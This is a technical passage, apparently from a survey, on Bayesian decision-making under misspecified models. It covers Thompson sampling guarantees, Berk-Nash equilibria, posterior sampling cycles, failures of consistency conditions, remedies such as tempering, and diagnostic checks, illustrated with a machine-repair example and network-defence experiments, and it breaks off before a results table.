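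Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study what an agent can still achieve with Thompson sampling, another name for posterior sampling. The environment may be partially observable, depend on the whole history and contain traps, but it must belong to a countable set of candidates, each with positive prior probability. The agent sees its rewards and keeps each candidate it draws for an "effective horizon", long enough to cover all but a small share ε of the discounted future. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this horizon is 90 steps. The agent gradually lowers ε, so the horizon grows.

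They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero in every candidate environment. The proof has three steps:

1. The posterior converges, and the true environment keeps a positive share of it. The candidates that retain weight come to agree with one another about the results of the agent's own behaviour.
2. The agent may draw any of these surviving candidates, so its behaviour includes the optimal policy for each of them with a probability that stays above some positive number. The candidates must therefore also agree about the results of each of these policies.
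3. Let ρ be the drawn environment and μ the true one. The optimal policy for μ has nearly the same value in ρ as in μ. The optimal policy for ρ does at least as well in ρ, and it has nearly the same value in μ. The agent is therefore close to the optimum in the true environment, even if ρ is false.

The guarantee holds on average but not with probability one. The chance that the agent is far from optimal at time t goes to zero as t grows, but the agent may still occasionally draw a bad candidate and follow it for a whole horizon.

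A Bayes-optimal agent generally lacks even this guarantee. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a bad enough prior can make such an agent follow almost any policy forever, as long as the policy yields some reward. Adding exploration phases can make the agent asymptotically optimal.

However, the theorem compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation onwards, so damage it has already done does not count against it. In the switch example, the posterior stays at 1/2 until the owner uses the switch. An owner who uses Thompson sampling will eventually draw A and use the switch. Under B this destroys the machine, after which every policy costs 1 per step and the owner counts as optimal. Any other asymptotically optimal agent must also use the switch, because it would otherwise fall short under A. The Bayes-optimal owner is not asymptotically optimal, because they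 avoid this gamble, which is ten times as expensive as constant repair.

To bound regret, which does count past damage, Leike and colleagues also assume recoverability, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to a position nearly as good as the one it would have had without its mistakes. Under this assumption and mild conditions on the discounting, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. The machine without the switch is recoverable, because a single repair undoes any fault.

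## What happens in the long run when no candidate is true?

An agent's policy determines which data the agent sees, the data determine which candidate fits best, and the best-fitting candidate determines the policy. If no candidate is true, this loop can cause the agent to settle permanently on one wrong candidate or switch between several forever.

A simpler version of the machine shows how. Suppose the owner sees every fault and fixes it at once, so no state is hidden. Each fault costs 1, and the owner can service the machine before each step for 0.1. The owner considers two candidates, both of which assume that servicing halves the probability of a fault. Servicing actually reduces it by more than half.

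| | Fault probability if skipped | Fault probability if serviced | Expected saving from servicing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reliable" candidate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Skip |
| "Fragile" candidate | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Service |
| Truth | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | Service |

Whichever model the owner believes, acting on it produces data that fit the other model better. If the owner believes the machine is fragile, they service it and then see faults in 8 per cent of steps, which fits "reliable" better. If they believe it is reliable, they skip the service and see faults in 25 per cent of steps, which fits "fragile" better.

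### Berk-Nash equilibrium

A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a steady state of this loop. Esponda and Pouzo define it for an agent that sees the state of the system. It consists of a policy σ and a distribution m over states and actions, for which there is some belief μ over the candidates that meets three conditions:

1. Optimality: σ is optimal for an agent that averages the candidates' transition probabilities over μ and never revises μ.
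2. Best fit: μ gives weight only to candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over m.
3. Stationarity: if the agent follows σ in the true system, m reproduces itself from one step to the next.

In the machine example, neither "always service" nor "always skip" is an equilibrium, because if the owner follows either policy, the opposite action is optimal under the candidate that fits best. In the only equilibrium, the owner chooses at random, servicing the machine in 86 per cent of steps. Both candidates then fit equally well, so any belief over them meets the second condition. If the owner assigns probability 1/2 to each, the expected saving from servicing equals its cost of 0.10, so the owner is indifferent between servicing and skipping.

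Hammar and colleagues adapt the definition to hidden states. Their version replaces m with the occupancy measure ν over state beliefs, and each player follows the rollout policy for its conjectures instead of an optimal policy. The conjectures must be consistent for ν, and ν must remain unchanged under those policies. If the players use plug-in beliefs from a wrong model, the best-fit condition must use the corrected discrepancy.

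Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the candidate set is compact, and the transition probabilities are continuous in θ. They also assume that arbitrarily close to every candidate there is one that gives positive probability to every transition that can happen. Their proof applies a fixed-point theorem to policies, distributions and beliefs together. Existence isn't guaranteed without random policies, as the machine example shows.

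### Why settled behaviour is usually an equilibrium

Suppose the agent's policy converges to σ and the frequencies of states and actions converge to m. By the concentration theorem, the posterior concentrates on the candidates that best fit m. It may keep moving among them, but some subsequence converges to a belief μ. σ must be optimal for μ, since otherwise the agent would keep choosing other actions whenever its posterior came close to μ. m must be stationary, because the true system produces it under a policy that converges to σ.

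Esponda and Pouzo show that this argument can fail for patient agents, because a policy that is optimal for an agent that is still learning need not be optimal for one whose belief is fixed. In their example, the agent chooses between a safe payment of 2/3 now and an option that costs 1/3. The option lets it choose one period later between a safe 2/3 and a risky investment, but by then it will have seen a state that reveals that the investment pays nothing. A learner foresees this and takes the safe payment now. An agent with a fixed belief of 1/2 ignores what the state reveals, expects 1.5 from the investment, and buys the option if it is patient enough. Taking the safe payment is therefore a stable outcome for some learners, but it is not part of any Berk-Nash equilibrium when the discount factor is above 3/4.

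Esponda and Pouzo rule out such cases by requiring exhaustive learning, which means that in the steady state the agent expects no action to change its belief. That belief can still be wrong. The theorem holds without this requirement for sufficiently impatient agents.

### Equilibria that the agent never reaches

The converse is false, because an equilibrium can exist without ever attracting the agent. To find out which equilibria do, Esponda and colleagues follow the frequencies of the agent's actions. Let σₜ now be the vector of these frequencies after t steps, and let xₜ₊₁ be the next action, written as a vector with a one for that action and zeros elsewhere. Then

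σₜ₊₁ = σₜ + (xₜ₊₁ − σₜ) / (t + 1)

The next action depends on the posterior, but after many steps the posterior depends almost entirely on σₜ, through the candidates that fit best. The frequencies therefore approximately follow

dσ/dτ = r − σ

where r is any mixture of actions that are optimal for some belief over the best-fitting candidates at σ, and τ grows like the logarithm of t. This is a differential inclusion, not an ordinary differential equation, because r can take several values when candidates or actions tie.

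Suppose the machine's owner always takes the action with the lower expected cost. While the share of steps with servicing is below 86 per cent, "fragile" fits the data better, so the owner services the machine and the share rises. Above 86 per cent, "reliable" fits better, so the owner doesn't service it and the share falls. The share converges to 86 per cent, although the owner never stops switching between the two actions. Nyarko showed in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can change prices forever. Esponda and colleagues show that action frequencies also converge in some of these examples.

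Even the frequencies can fail to converge. In another of their examples, an agent with three actions wrongly believes that its action does not affect what it observes. Data from action 1 make it prefer action 2, data from action 2 make it prefer action 3, and data from action 3 make it prefer action 1. The only equilibrium gives each action a third of the steps, but the frequencies move away from it after any small disturbance and converge to it with probability zero. They cycle instead, and since τ is logarithmic, each cycle takes a fixed multiple of the number of steps the previous one took.

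Such cycles cannot occur if θ is a single number between 0 and 1, every mixture of actions has a unique best fit, and only finitely many values of θ belong to an equilibrium. The posterior then converges to one of those values. The owner's two candidates violate the uniqueness condition because they tie at 86 per cent. If the owner instead considered every fault rate from 0.1 to 0.3, still assuming that servicing halves it, the posterior would settle on 0.2. At that rate the owner is indifferent about servicing, and would service the machine in 74 per cent of steps.

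Two further results narrow the possible limits. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that an action can be a long-run limit only if every best-fitting prediction can justify it. If several candidates tie, the posterior may swing between them, as in Berk's coin example, and the agent will eventually drop an action that only one of them supports. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, eliminate candidates one after another. If a candidate predicts worse than a rival whatever the agent does, its posterior probability goes to zero, and they repeat the comparison among the rest. If only one is left, the posterior converges to it. Their condition for convergence excludes problems where the agent's choice of action determines what it can learn.

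### Posterior sampling between two wrong models

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies such problems for an agent that uses posterior sampling. Its basic case has two actions and two candidates, and the candidates need not be true.

Let π be the posterior probability that the machine is fragile, and S = ln[π/(1 − π)] the log odds. After a service, a fault adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10 to S, and a step without a fault subtracts 0.11. The true fault probability is 0.08, so S falls by 0.014 on average. If the owner skips the service, a fault again adds 1.10, but a step without one subtracts 0.25. The true fault probability is then 0.25, so S rises by 0.086 on average.

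Under posterior sampling, the owner draws "fragile" and services the machine with probability π. The expected change in S is therefore

−0.014 π + 0.086 (1 − π)

This is positive when π is below 0.86 and negative when π is above 0.86. The posterior cannot settle at 0 or 1, because the data move it away from both values.

For normally distributed rewards, Dai and colleagues prove that the distribution of π converges to a unique limit spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1, whatever the prior. The posterior itself never settles, and it is often overconfident. A diffusion approximation for the machine suggests that the owner is over 95 per cent sure that the machine is fragile for more than half of the time. Someone who saw the posterior at such a moment could easily conclude that the owner had finished learning.

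The share of serviced steps is still predictable. S neither grows nor falls in proportion to time, so its expected changes must average out to zero, which happens when 86 per cent of steps are serviced. The Berk-Nash equilibrium gives the same share. The belief, however, falls outside the Berk-Nash framework, because the equilibrium holds it at 1/2, whereas here it fluctuates around an average of 0.86.

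Even with the same two candidates, the outcome depends on the true fault rates, because they determine which candidate each action's data favour. Data from serviced steps favour "fragile" if more than 9.2 per cent of those steps have a fault, and data from skipped steps favour it if more than 18.6 per cent do.

| True fault probability, serviced / skipped | Servicing favours | Skipping favours | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per step |
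|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 / 0.25 | Reliable | Fragile | Switches forever | 0.01 |
| 0.12 / 0.16 | Fragile | Reliable | Locks into either action | 0.06 or 0 |
| 0.12 / 0.25 | Fragile | Fragile | Always services | 0 |
| 0.03 / 0.17 | Reliable | Reliable | Always skips | 0.04 |

Dai and colleagues call the pattern in the top row self-defeating and the one below it self-confirming. In the self-confirming case, both possible end points are Berk-Nash equilibria, and which one the owner reaches depends on early luck. An owner who starts from even odds has a roughly equal chance of ending up at either. The paper's appendix presents a general formula for this chance, but it instead gives the belief at which the two drifts cancel. The formula does not depend on the prior, and it makes a candidate less likely to win when the data from that candidate's own action support it more strongly.

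The paper also applies this classification to a monopolist who misjudges how strongly demand responds to price and considers two possible levels of demand. A monopolist who underestimates the response may switch prices forever, because it sells less than expected at the high price and more than expected at the low price. A monopolist who overestimates the response always settles on one price.

With more candidates, the log odds form a vector, and the action that is best under each candidate shifts this vector in a fixed direction on average. All the candidates can remain in the posterior only if some weighted average of these shifts is zero. If the shifts are random, independent and symmetric around zero, Dai and colleagues show that the probability that such a weighted average exists is 2^(1−M) for M candidates, or 1 in 512 for ten. The posterior will then usually drop some candidates, but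 its probability can keep moving among the rest.

### Systems without an equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo's existence theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, although two of their three examples have infinite ones. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to compact sets of states and actions under continuity conditions. It also allows unbounded states, such as wealth or prices, under further conditions, one of which keeps the system from drifting off to infinity.

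The paper shows with an example why that condition is needed. The next state is a₀ times the present one plus normal noise, and the agent has nothing to decide. If a₀ is below 1, the state has a stable long-run distribution and an equilibrium exists. If a₀ is 1 or more, the state spreads out without limit, so no distribution m can meet the stationarity condition. Misspecification does not cause this failure, because the candidate set contains the truth. Without noise, a state that starts at zero stays there, so the paper is mistaken when it also denies that an equilibrium exists in the noiseless case with a₀ above 1.

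The extension does not automatically cover hidden states. A POMDP restated in terms of beliefs about the state has a compact set of states, but the theorem also requires candidates that give positive probability to every next state that can occur. If each candidate updates the belief with its own probabilities, different candidates generally lead to different next beliefs, so this requirement fails.

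### What misspecification costs

In the bottom row of the table, "reliable" predicts better than "fragile" under both actions, so the posterior concentrates on it. Skipping is optimal under "reliable" but has a cost of 0.17 per step, whereas servicing, which is optimal under "fragile", would have a cost of 0.13. Dai and colleagues list zero long-run regret for cases in which one candidate fits better under both actions, but this holds only if the better action is also optimal under that candidate.

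To see where the loss comes from, let J(π, θ) be the average cost of policy π under parameter θ. The agent follows π̂, the best policy for its conjecture θ̂, while π* is the best policy for the true θ. Its loss J(π̂, θ) − J(π*, θ) is the sum of three terms:

[ J(π̂, θ) − J(π̂, θ̂) ] + [ J(π̂, θ̂) − J(π*, θ̂) ] + [ J(π*, θ̂) − J(π*, θ) ]

The first term is the error in the predicted cost of the policy the agent follows, which the agent can detect from its data. The middle term is never positive, because π̂ is optimal under θ̂. The last term is the error in the predicted cost of the policy the agent should have followed, on which it may have no data. For the machine, the terms are 0.07, −0.05 and 0.02, which add up to the loss of 0.04.

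A larger candidate set can improve the predictions but make the decisions worse. With the original fault rates of 0.08 and 0.25, including every rate from 0.1 to 0.3 as a candidate reduces the long-run discrepancy from 0.020 to 0.004. But the owner then skips the service in 26 per cent of steps instead of 14 per cent, and the average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.018.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows how a wrong belief can sustain itself and lead to bad decisions. Workers do not know how often job offers arrive, and they wrongly assume that the frequency is unrelated to layoffs. Suppose that good and bad times are equally common. In good times, an unemployed worker gets an offer with probability 0.8 and an employed one loses the job with probability 0.05. In bad times, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.15. The average chance of an offer is 0.6, but just after a layoff it is only 0.5,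 because layoffs are concentrated in bad times. Workers see whether offers arrive only while they are unemployed, so they underestimate the average chance and accept wages that they should refuse. Because they refuse fewer jobs, a larger share of their time unemployed comes just after a layoff, which lowers their estimate further.

The loss from misspecification is not always large. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, derives an upper bound on the welfare lost in a steady state and relates the bound to features of the environment. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, an earlier version of the joint paper, simulated an agent that assumed a quadratic relation between its action and its reward, when the true curve had a narrow dip around its peak. The most probable parameter vector never settled, yet average regret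 remained fairly close to that of a correctly specified agent. The theory in that version only bounds average regret by a constant, which is true of any policy if rewards are bounded.

### Tempering the likelihood

One remedy is to make the agent learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

μₜ(θ) ∝ Lₜ(θ)^η μ₀(θ)

With η = 0.1, ten observations count as much as one does in the ordinary update. When the state is hidden, the exponent should apply only to the parameter update. If the agent also applied it when updating its belief about the state, it would treat each alarm as weaker evidence of a fault.

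Tempering is meant to keep a misspecified posterior from becoming confident too quickly. For the earlier owner who alternates between running and repairing, the chance that one of the two wrong candidates holds more than 95 per cent of the posterior after 10,000 running steps is 75 per cent with the ordinary posterior and about 0.2 per cent with η = 0.1. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports a related benefit in regression. When the noise did not behave as the model assumed, the ordinary posterior favoured models that were too complex, and a small enough η corrected this.

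Tempering also steadies the posterior of the owner who switches forever under posterior sampling. It multiplies the average change in the log odds by η and the variance of the changes by η², so the drift towards 0.86 becomes stronger relative to the noise. With η = 0.01, the posterior is within about 0.03 of that value roughly two-thirds of the time.

However, the owner's average cost does not change. Whatever η is, the drifts still cancel when the owner services at 86 per cent of steps, so the owner skips as many services as before. Tempering also does not help the owner who always skips, because under a fixed policy a tempered posterior still concentrates on the candidate with the smallest discrepancy, only more slowly. In the self-confirming case, a small η makes the outcome depend less on early luck and more on the prior, which may be no better a guide.

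With this caution, an agent whose model is correctly specified needs about 1/η times as much data to reach the same confidence. Choosing η is also difficult. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it by how well draws from the tempered posterior predict the next observation, but they study data that the learner does not influence. An agent that acts on its posterior takes different actions under a different η and so collects different data, and predicting those data better need not lower its costs.

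## Which regularity conditions fail in practice, and how does it show?

The concentration theorem guarantees the best available fit only if its assumptions hold. When one fails, the program may stop with a division by zero, but more often it keeps running and returns a narrow posterior that is wrong.

### Probabilities of zero

Suppose the machine's owner considers only two candidates, that the alarm is always right or that it is always wrong. In fact, the alarm sounds at the usual rates of 0.2 when the machine is working and 0.8 when it is faulty. The owner keeps running the machine and observes silence, then an alarm, then silence again.

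| Observation | Probability if always right | Probability if always wrong | Posterior on "always right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Alarm | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silence | 0 | Already excluded | Undefined |

If the alarm were always wrong, the first silence would mean a fault, and the alarm could not sound while the machine stayed faulty. If it were always right, the alarm would mean a fault, and the later silence would be impossible. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, just after the owner was certain of one candidate. An owner who repairs at every step reaches this division as soon as there has been one alarm and one silence, which takes 5.25 steps on average.

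Hammar and colleagues analyse the same two candidates for the alerts of a single server. Let p be the true probability of an alert when the server is safe, meaning no attacker has compromised it. When p = 1/2, both candidates have an infinite discrepancy and so formally count as consistent. Hammar and colleagues therefore plot a family of Berk-Nash equilibria, one for each way of dividing the posterior probability between the two candidates. But their definition requires an equilibrium to be a limit of the learning process, and that process breaks down once a safe server has produced both an alert and a silence.

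They also conclude that no equilibrium exists for p = 1 and q = 0, where the alert is always wrong. This contradicts their own formula, which puts the share of time that the defender believes the server to be safe at

1 / (1 + ρq + (1 − ρ)p)

where ρ is the posterior weight on "always right". With all the weight on the true candidate, ρ is 0 and the share is one half, which gives a valid equilibrium.

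When the observed history is impossible under every candidate model, a running system produces an error message or a posterior full of undefined values. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, suggest returning to the prior in this case. That is enough for their proofs, but an operator who did it automatically would discard all the evidence and hide the cause of the failure.

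A better repair is to replace each observation probability Z with (1 − λ)Z + λ/|O|, where |O| is the number of possible observations, so that no observation has probability zero. With λ = 0.02 and two observations, every probability is at least 0.01. This raises a candidate's discrepancy by at most 0.02 per step, but it also makes a correct candidate slightly wrong.

Wrongly treating a transition as impossible causes less trouble when the state is hidden. If the owner's model assumes that repairs never fail but they sometimes do, every candidate still allows the alarm to sound or stay silent. No observation then eliminates a candidate, although the model is misspecified. When the state is visible, a single observed transition can eliminate a candidate that rules it out. *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) therefore requires all candidates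 for a Markov process to rule out the same transitions.

### Probabilities near zero

Bayes' rule still works when a candidate value gives an observation a probability of 0.001, but that single observation then has a large effect on the posterior. Suppose the owner knows that the machine is faulty and compares θ = 0.999 with θ = 0.7. Each alarm multiplies the odds of 0.999 by 1.43, so ten alarms bring them to 35 to 1. A single silence then divides the odds by 300, leaving them at about 9 to 1 against 0.999. If the true value is 0.99, the owner now favors 0.7 even though 0.999 is much the better candidate, and about six more alarms are needed to return to even odds.

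An operator would see long, steady climbs in the log odds, broken by sudden drops. Small observation probabilities also weaken the theory, because the Lipschitz constant in the concentration proof grows like 1/ε, where ε is the smallest observation probability. Fudenberg and colleagues give a finer bound, which depends on the ratio between an outcome's observed frequency and the probability that a candidate gives it. A tiny probability is therefore harmless as long as the event is about as rare as the candidate predicts. The floor of 0.01 also helps, because it prevents any single observation from changing the odds between two candidates by a factor of more than 99.

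### A prior that leaves out the truth

If the prior gives a region probability zero, the posterior does too, however much data arrives. Suppose the machine is always faulty, the true θ is 0.3, and the owner's prior is uniform between 0.5 and 0.9. The posterior then concentrates at the lower edge, 0.5. After 100 steps with 30 alarms, its standard deviation is about 0.011. If the true θ were 0.7, which is inside the interval, and the alarm had sounded 70 times, the standard deviation would be about 0.045. The owner with the wrong prior looks about four times as certain. A posterior that concentrates at the edge of the candidate set, and narrows in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/√t, is a sign that the set is too small.

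The obvious repair is to spread a little prior probability over a much wider set of parameter values. A true value that starts with very little probability still catches up surprisingly quickly. If the true value is 0.7 and the prior odds are a million to one in favor of a rival value of 0.5, the two become equally probable after about 170 steps with a faulty machine.

With few steps, even a small error in the prior can matter. Simchowitz and colleagues compare two agents that use posterior sampling, one with the correct prior and one with a wrong prior. Over H steps, their expected total rewards differ by at most

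2H² × (distance between the priors) × (range of rewards)

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of candidates. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the dependence on H² is unavoidable in the worst case, and they extend the bound to POMDPs. With a distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss over ten steps is at most 2 out of a possible 10. From 50 steps onwards the bound exceeds the total possible reward and is useless, although by then the agent has had more time to correct its prior.

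### Candidate sets without an edge

The concentration theorem also requires a compact candidate set. Programmers often violate this condition when they replace a probability θ with an unbounded number x, where θ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), because unbounded numbers are easier to handle. If the alarm never misses a fault, the true θ is 1 and no finite x is correct. With a prior that is uniform in θ, the posterior median of x is 5.0 after 100 alarms from a faulty machine and 9.6 after 10,000. The median grows without bound, but the failure is harmless here because the predicted probability of an alarm is already close to 1. The operator can recognise the failure by plotting θ next to x and fix it by limiting x to a bounded interval.

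If the parameter set is unbounded, there is also no single number of observations that brings the estimate close to the truth for every possible true value. Suppose a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean m, and the prior for m is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After n readings, the estimate is still too small by m/(n + 1) on average. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 99 readings if m = 10 and 9,999 if m = 1,000. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that, in general, a prior over an infinite line must give arbitrarily little probability to some intervals of any fixed length, so no fixed number of observations can outweigh it everywhere.

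### Infinitely many parameters

A POMDP with a fixed, finite number of states and observations has finitely many parameters. If the designer leaves the number of states or the shape of a distribution open, the model has infinitely many, and a prior with full support is no longer enough to guarantee a consistent posterior.

Suppose the owner wants to learn the distribution of the machine's running times between breakdowns. The owner gives probability 1/2 to a continuous distribution G from the manufacturer's handbook and 1/2 to a Dirichlet process centred on G, which is a prior over all possible distributions. Its concentration α works like a number of imaginary observations in favour of G. The combined prior puts some probability arbitrarily close to every distribution of running times, yet the posterior always settles on G.

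Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process puts all its probability on separate points, so it predicts that exact running times will recur. Real running times, measured precisely, never repeat. With α = 1, the likelihood of N distinct values under the process is 1/N! times their likelihood under G, the handbook's distribution. After ten breakdowns the odds are 3.6 million to 1 in favour of the handbook, whatever the running times were.

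Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, attributes this kind of example to Ferguson and colleagues and shows that a more natural prior can fail in the same way. The analyst uses only the Dirichlet process but puts a prior on α in order to learn how far to trust G. Each new distinct value is evidence for a larger α, so α runs off to infinity. The outcome depends on how quickly its prior falls off:

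| Prior on α | Posterior settles on |
|---|---|
| Half-normal | The true distribution |
| Exponential with rate 1 | A mixture: 68 per cent truth, 32 per cent G |
| Half-Cauchy | G |

Under the half-Cauchy prior, the most probable α after N observations is about N²/4. With 1,000 observations that is 250,000, so the data get 0.4 per cent of the weight in the estimate. Linero saw this mistake when reviewing the work of an analyst who wanted to express ignorance about α. An operator would see the estimate move closer to the initial guess as data accumulate. Linero fixes this by choosing α according to how well the estimate predicts held-out observations.

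Older examples showed how widespread the problem is. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, the posterior for independent data is consistent exactly on the support of the prior if there are finitely many possible observations, but consistency can fail if there are countably infinitely many. The owner can therefore solve the problem in principle by recording running times in whole hours, up to some maximum. But if the times are spread evenly over 10,000 hours, the first repeated time typically comes after about 125 breakdowns, when the odds in favour of G are already more than 10²⁰⁰ to 1.

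Freedman constructed the first counterexample to posterior consistency in 1963. As *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts, some statisticians objected that one had to know the truth to build the harmful prior. Freedman also found priors with full support that avoid this objection. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) calls inconsistency the rule in infinite-dimensional problems and cites a prior with full support that is consistent only for a topologically small set of truths.

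Small changes to a good prior can make it inconsistent. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that adding a single point mass to a consistent prior for distributions on the integers can be enough. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998), the unknown function may depend on any number of yes-or-no characteristics. Normal priors for its values always give consistent estimates, but flat priors usually give inconsistent ones.

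Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, study independent data and priors that meet Schwartz's Kullback-Leibler condition. The posterior then always converges to the true distribution in the weak sense that it gets the probability of every interval approximately right. The only known example in which it still fails to converge to the true density is Barron's. In that example, the true density is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the prior gives half its mass to densities that jump between 0 and 2 on very many small pieces. Some of these densities equal 2 at every data point, so they give n observations a likelihood 2ⁿ times the true one. Bariletto and Walker argue that such a failure requires a prior tailored to the unknown truth.

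The two views are compatible because the Dirichlet process, whose distributions give any exact running time probability zero, violates Schwartz's condition. A designer should therefore check this condition, since full support alone does not guarantee consistency. If the agent is misspecified, no candidate meets the condition. Grünwald and Langford show that, under misspecification, Bayesian classification can keep making more errors than the best available classifier however much data it gets, even with only countably many models.

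### Parameters that drift

The theorem requires θ to stay fixed, but detectors wear out and the number of users on a network changes. In one simulation by Hammar and colleagues, the number of clients changes at every step, and the posterior never converges.

A posterior can also converge to a value that was never true. Suppose a faulty machine's alarm rate is 0.9 for 1,000 steps and 0.5 for the next 1,000. The posterior over all values of θ then centres on 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.01, because the posterior fits the frequencies in the whole record. Fudenberg and colleagues prove this for any sequence of observations.

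With two candidates, the danger is delay. In another of Hammar and colleagues' test scenarios, the distribution of alerts caused by ordinary clients changes after about 50 steps:

| Alert | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Medium priority | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High priority | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Suppose the defender has these two candidates and knows that all the traffic comes from clients. On average, each observation adds 0.44 to the log odds of the first candidate before the change and subtracts 0.57 after it. The 50 steps before the change raise the log odds by about 22, so it takes about 39 steps to return to even odds. After 1,000 earlier steps, it would take about 780. The delay is proportional to how long the old model was right.

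One remedy is a forgetting factor φ between 0 and 1. Before each update, the agent raises its posterior to the power φ:

μₜ(θ) ∝ p_θ(oₜ | b^θₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) μₜ₋₁(θ)^φ

Tempering weakens every observation equally, whereas this rule weakens old ones more than new ones. With φ = 0.9, an observation loses half its weight in about seven steps.

A change-point model instead allows θ to change over time, for example by switching to the other candidate with probability 0.01 at each step. The parameter then becomes another hidden state, and the agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The figures in the table are calculated assuming that each observation provides the average amount of evidence.

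| Update | Log odds before the change | Steps back to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after 50 steps | 22 | 39 |
| Ordinary, after 1,000 steps | 441 | 780 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Change-point model, 1 per cent per step | 4.0 | 6 |

Both remedies reduce certainty. With the forgetting factor, the wrong candidate looks better by chance in 1 to 2 per cent of steps, even if nothing ever changes. The change-point model needs a switching rate, which the designer has to guess or estimate.

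A hidden state makes drift harder to recognise. In this scenario, an attacker's alerts before the change have the same distribution as the clients' alerts after it. A defender who doesn't know where the alerts come from may therefore mistake the change for an attack.

### Approximate computation

Even when all the assumptions hold, the program can compute the posterior incorrectly. A particle filter that has lost most of its parameter values produces a narrow posterior, which looks just like successful learning. The simplest test is to run several filters on the same record with different random seeds. If the data contain no information about θ, each filter's posterior will eventually concentrate on a single value, but that value will differ between filters. More particles, or new parameter values drawn using the full history, should bring the posteriors closer together.

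Running with different seeds doesn't reveal a wrong plug-in belief, because every run contains the same error. To detect it, the designer can simulate a machine with a known θ and check whether the update finds that value, but the simulation has to be long. For the owner who tracks the state under θ = 0.5 when the truth is 0.7, the false value gains only about 0.0011 in log-odds per running step, so it takes roughly 4,000 running steps to reach odds of 100 to 1. It is quicker to run the exact update for a few candidate values of θ on the same history and compare their likelihoods.

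### Checks on a running system

An operator does not know the true θ but can compare the agent's predictions with what happens. Let p̂ₖ be the probability that the agent gave to an alarm at step k, and let yₖ be 1 if the alarm sounded and 0 otherwise. If the predictions are correct, the quantity

Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ) / √( Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) )

is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a long record. An agent that has settled on 0.5 for a faulty machine with a true rate of 0.7 reaches a value of about 4 after 100 steps, which chance would almost never produce. Smaller errors take longer to find. If the owner runs and repairs in turn and predicts 0.27 when the true probability is 0.25, the value reaches 2 in size only after about 2,000 running steps. The operator should also calculate it separately for each action and for low and high fault beliefs, because errors in opposite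 directions can cancel.

The second check compares the log-probability of each observation with the value the agent expected. If the predictions are correct, the average difference goes to zero by the martingale argument in the concentration proof. Suppose the agent has settled on θ = 0.9 for the same faulty machine. It expects an average log-probability of −0.33 per step but gets −0.76, a gap of more than three standard errors after 25 steps. The check also works for more than two kinds of observation, but it should not replace the first check because it cannot detect errors when the agent predicts 0.5. An alarm and silence then both have log-probability ln 0.5, so the average matches the expected value whatever the machine does.

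The third check measures how much the posterior moves. If the model is correct and the update is exact, the posterior probability of any candidate is a martingale. Its changes at different steps are then uncorrelated, so the expected sum of their squares equals the variance of the final probability. For a prior probability of 1/2, this variance is at most 0.25 however long the agent learns, and the chance that the sum ever exceeds 5 is at most 5 per cent. In Berk's example, where the coin is fair but the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.25 and 0.75, the expected sum is about 14 after 10,000 tosses. A sum that keeps growing after the posterior should have settled indicates that the parameter is drifting or that every candidate is wrong.

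If the owner always repairs, the model passes all three checks even when its fault rate is completely wrong, because every candidate model predicts the alarm correctly after a repair. Testing the fault rate requires running the machine.

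## How has the approach done in experiments?

In published experiments, the posterior often settles on the best candidate within a few dozen steps. However, most of these tests are easy because the candidate list is short, it contains the truth or a value near it, and a simulator produces the data. The most detailed tests of a misspecified learner come from network defence.

### Learning about an attacker

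Hammar and colleagues built a digital twin, a working virtual copy of a company network with 64 servers, and ran ten types of attack on it. They measured the alerts about 100,000 times and used the frequencies as observation probabilities. In four of their five scenarios, the attacker and defender interacted only in a simulation that drew its alerts from the same frequencies. The defender's model of the alerts was therefore guaranteed to be correct in those scenarios, except where part of it was left unknown.

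In the simulation, the defender uses Conjectural Online Learning. An intrusion on s servers has a cost of s^(5/4) per step, so the cost is 17.8 when ten servers are compromised. Resetting the servers adds 1 to the cost if no server is compromised and subtracts 1 otherwise. The table gives Hammar and colleagues' main results, obtained with 20 random seeds.

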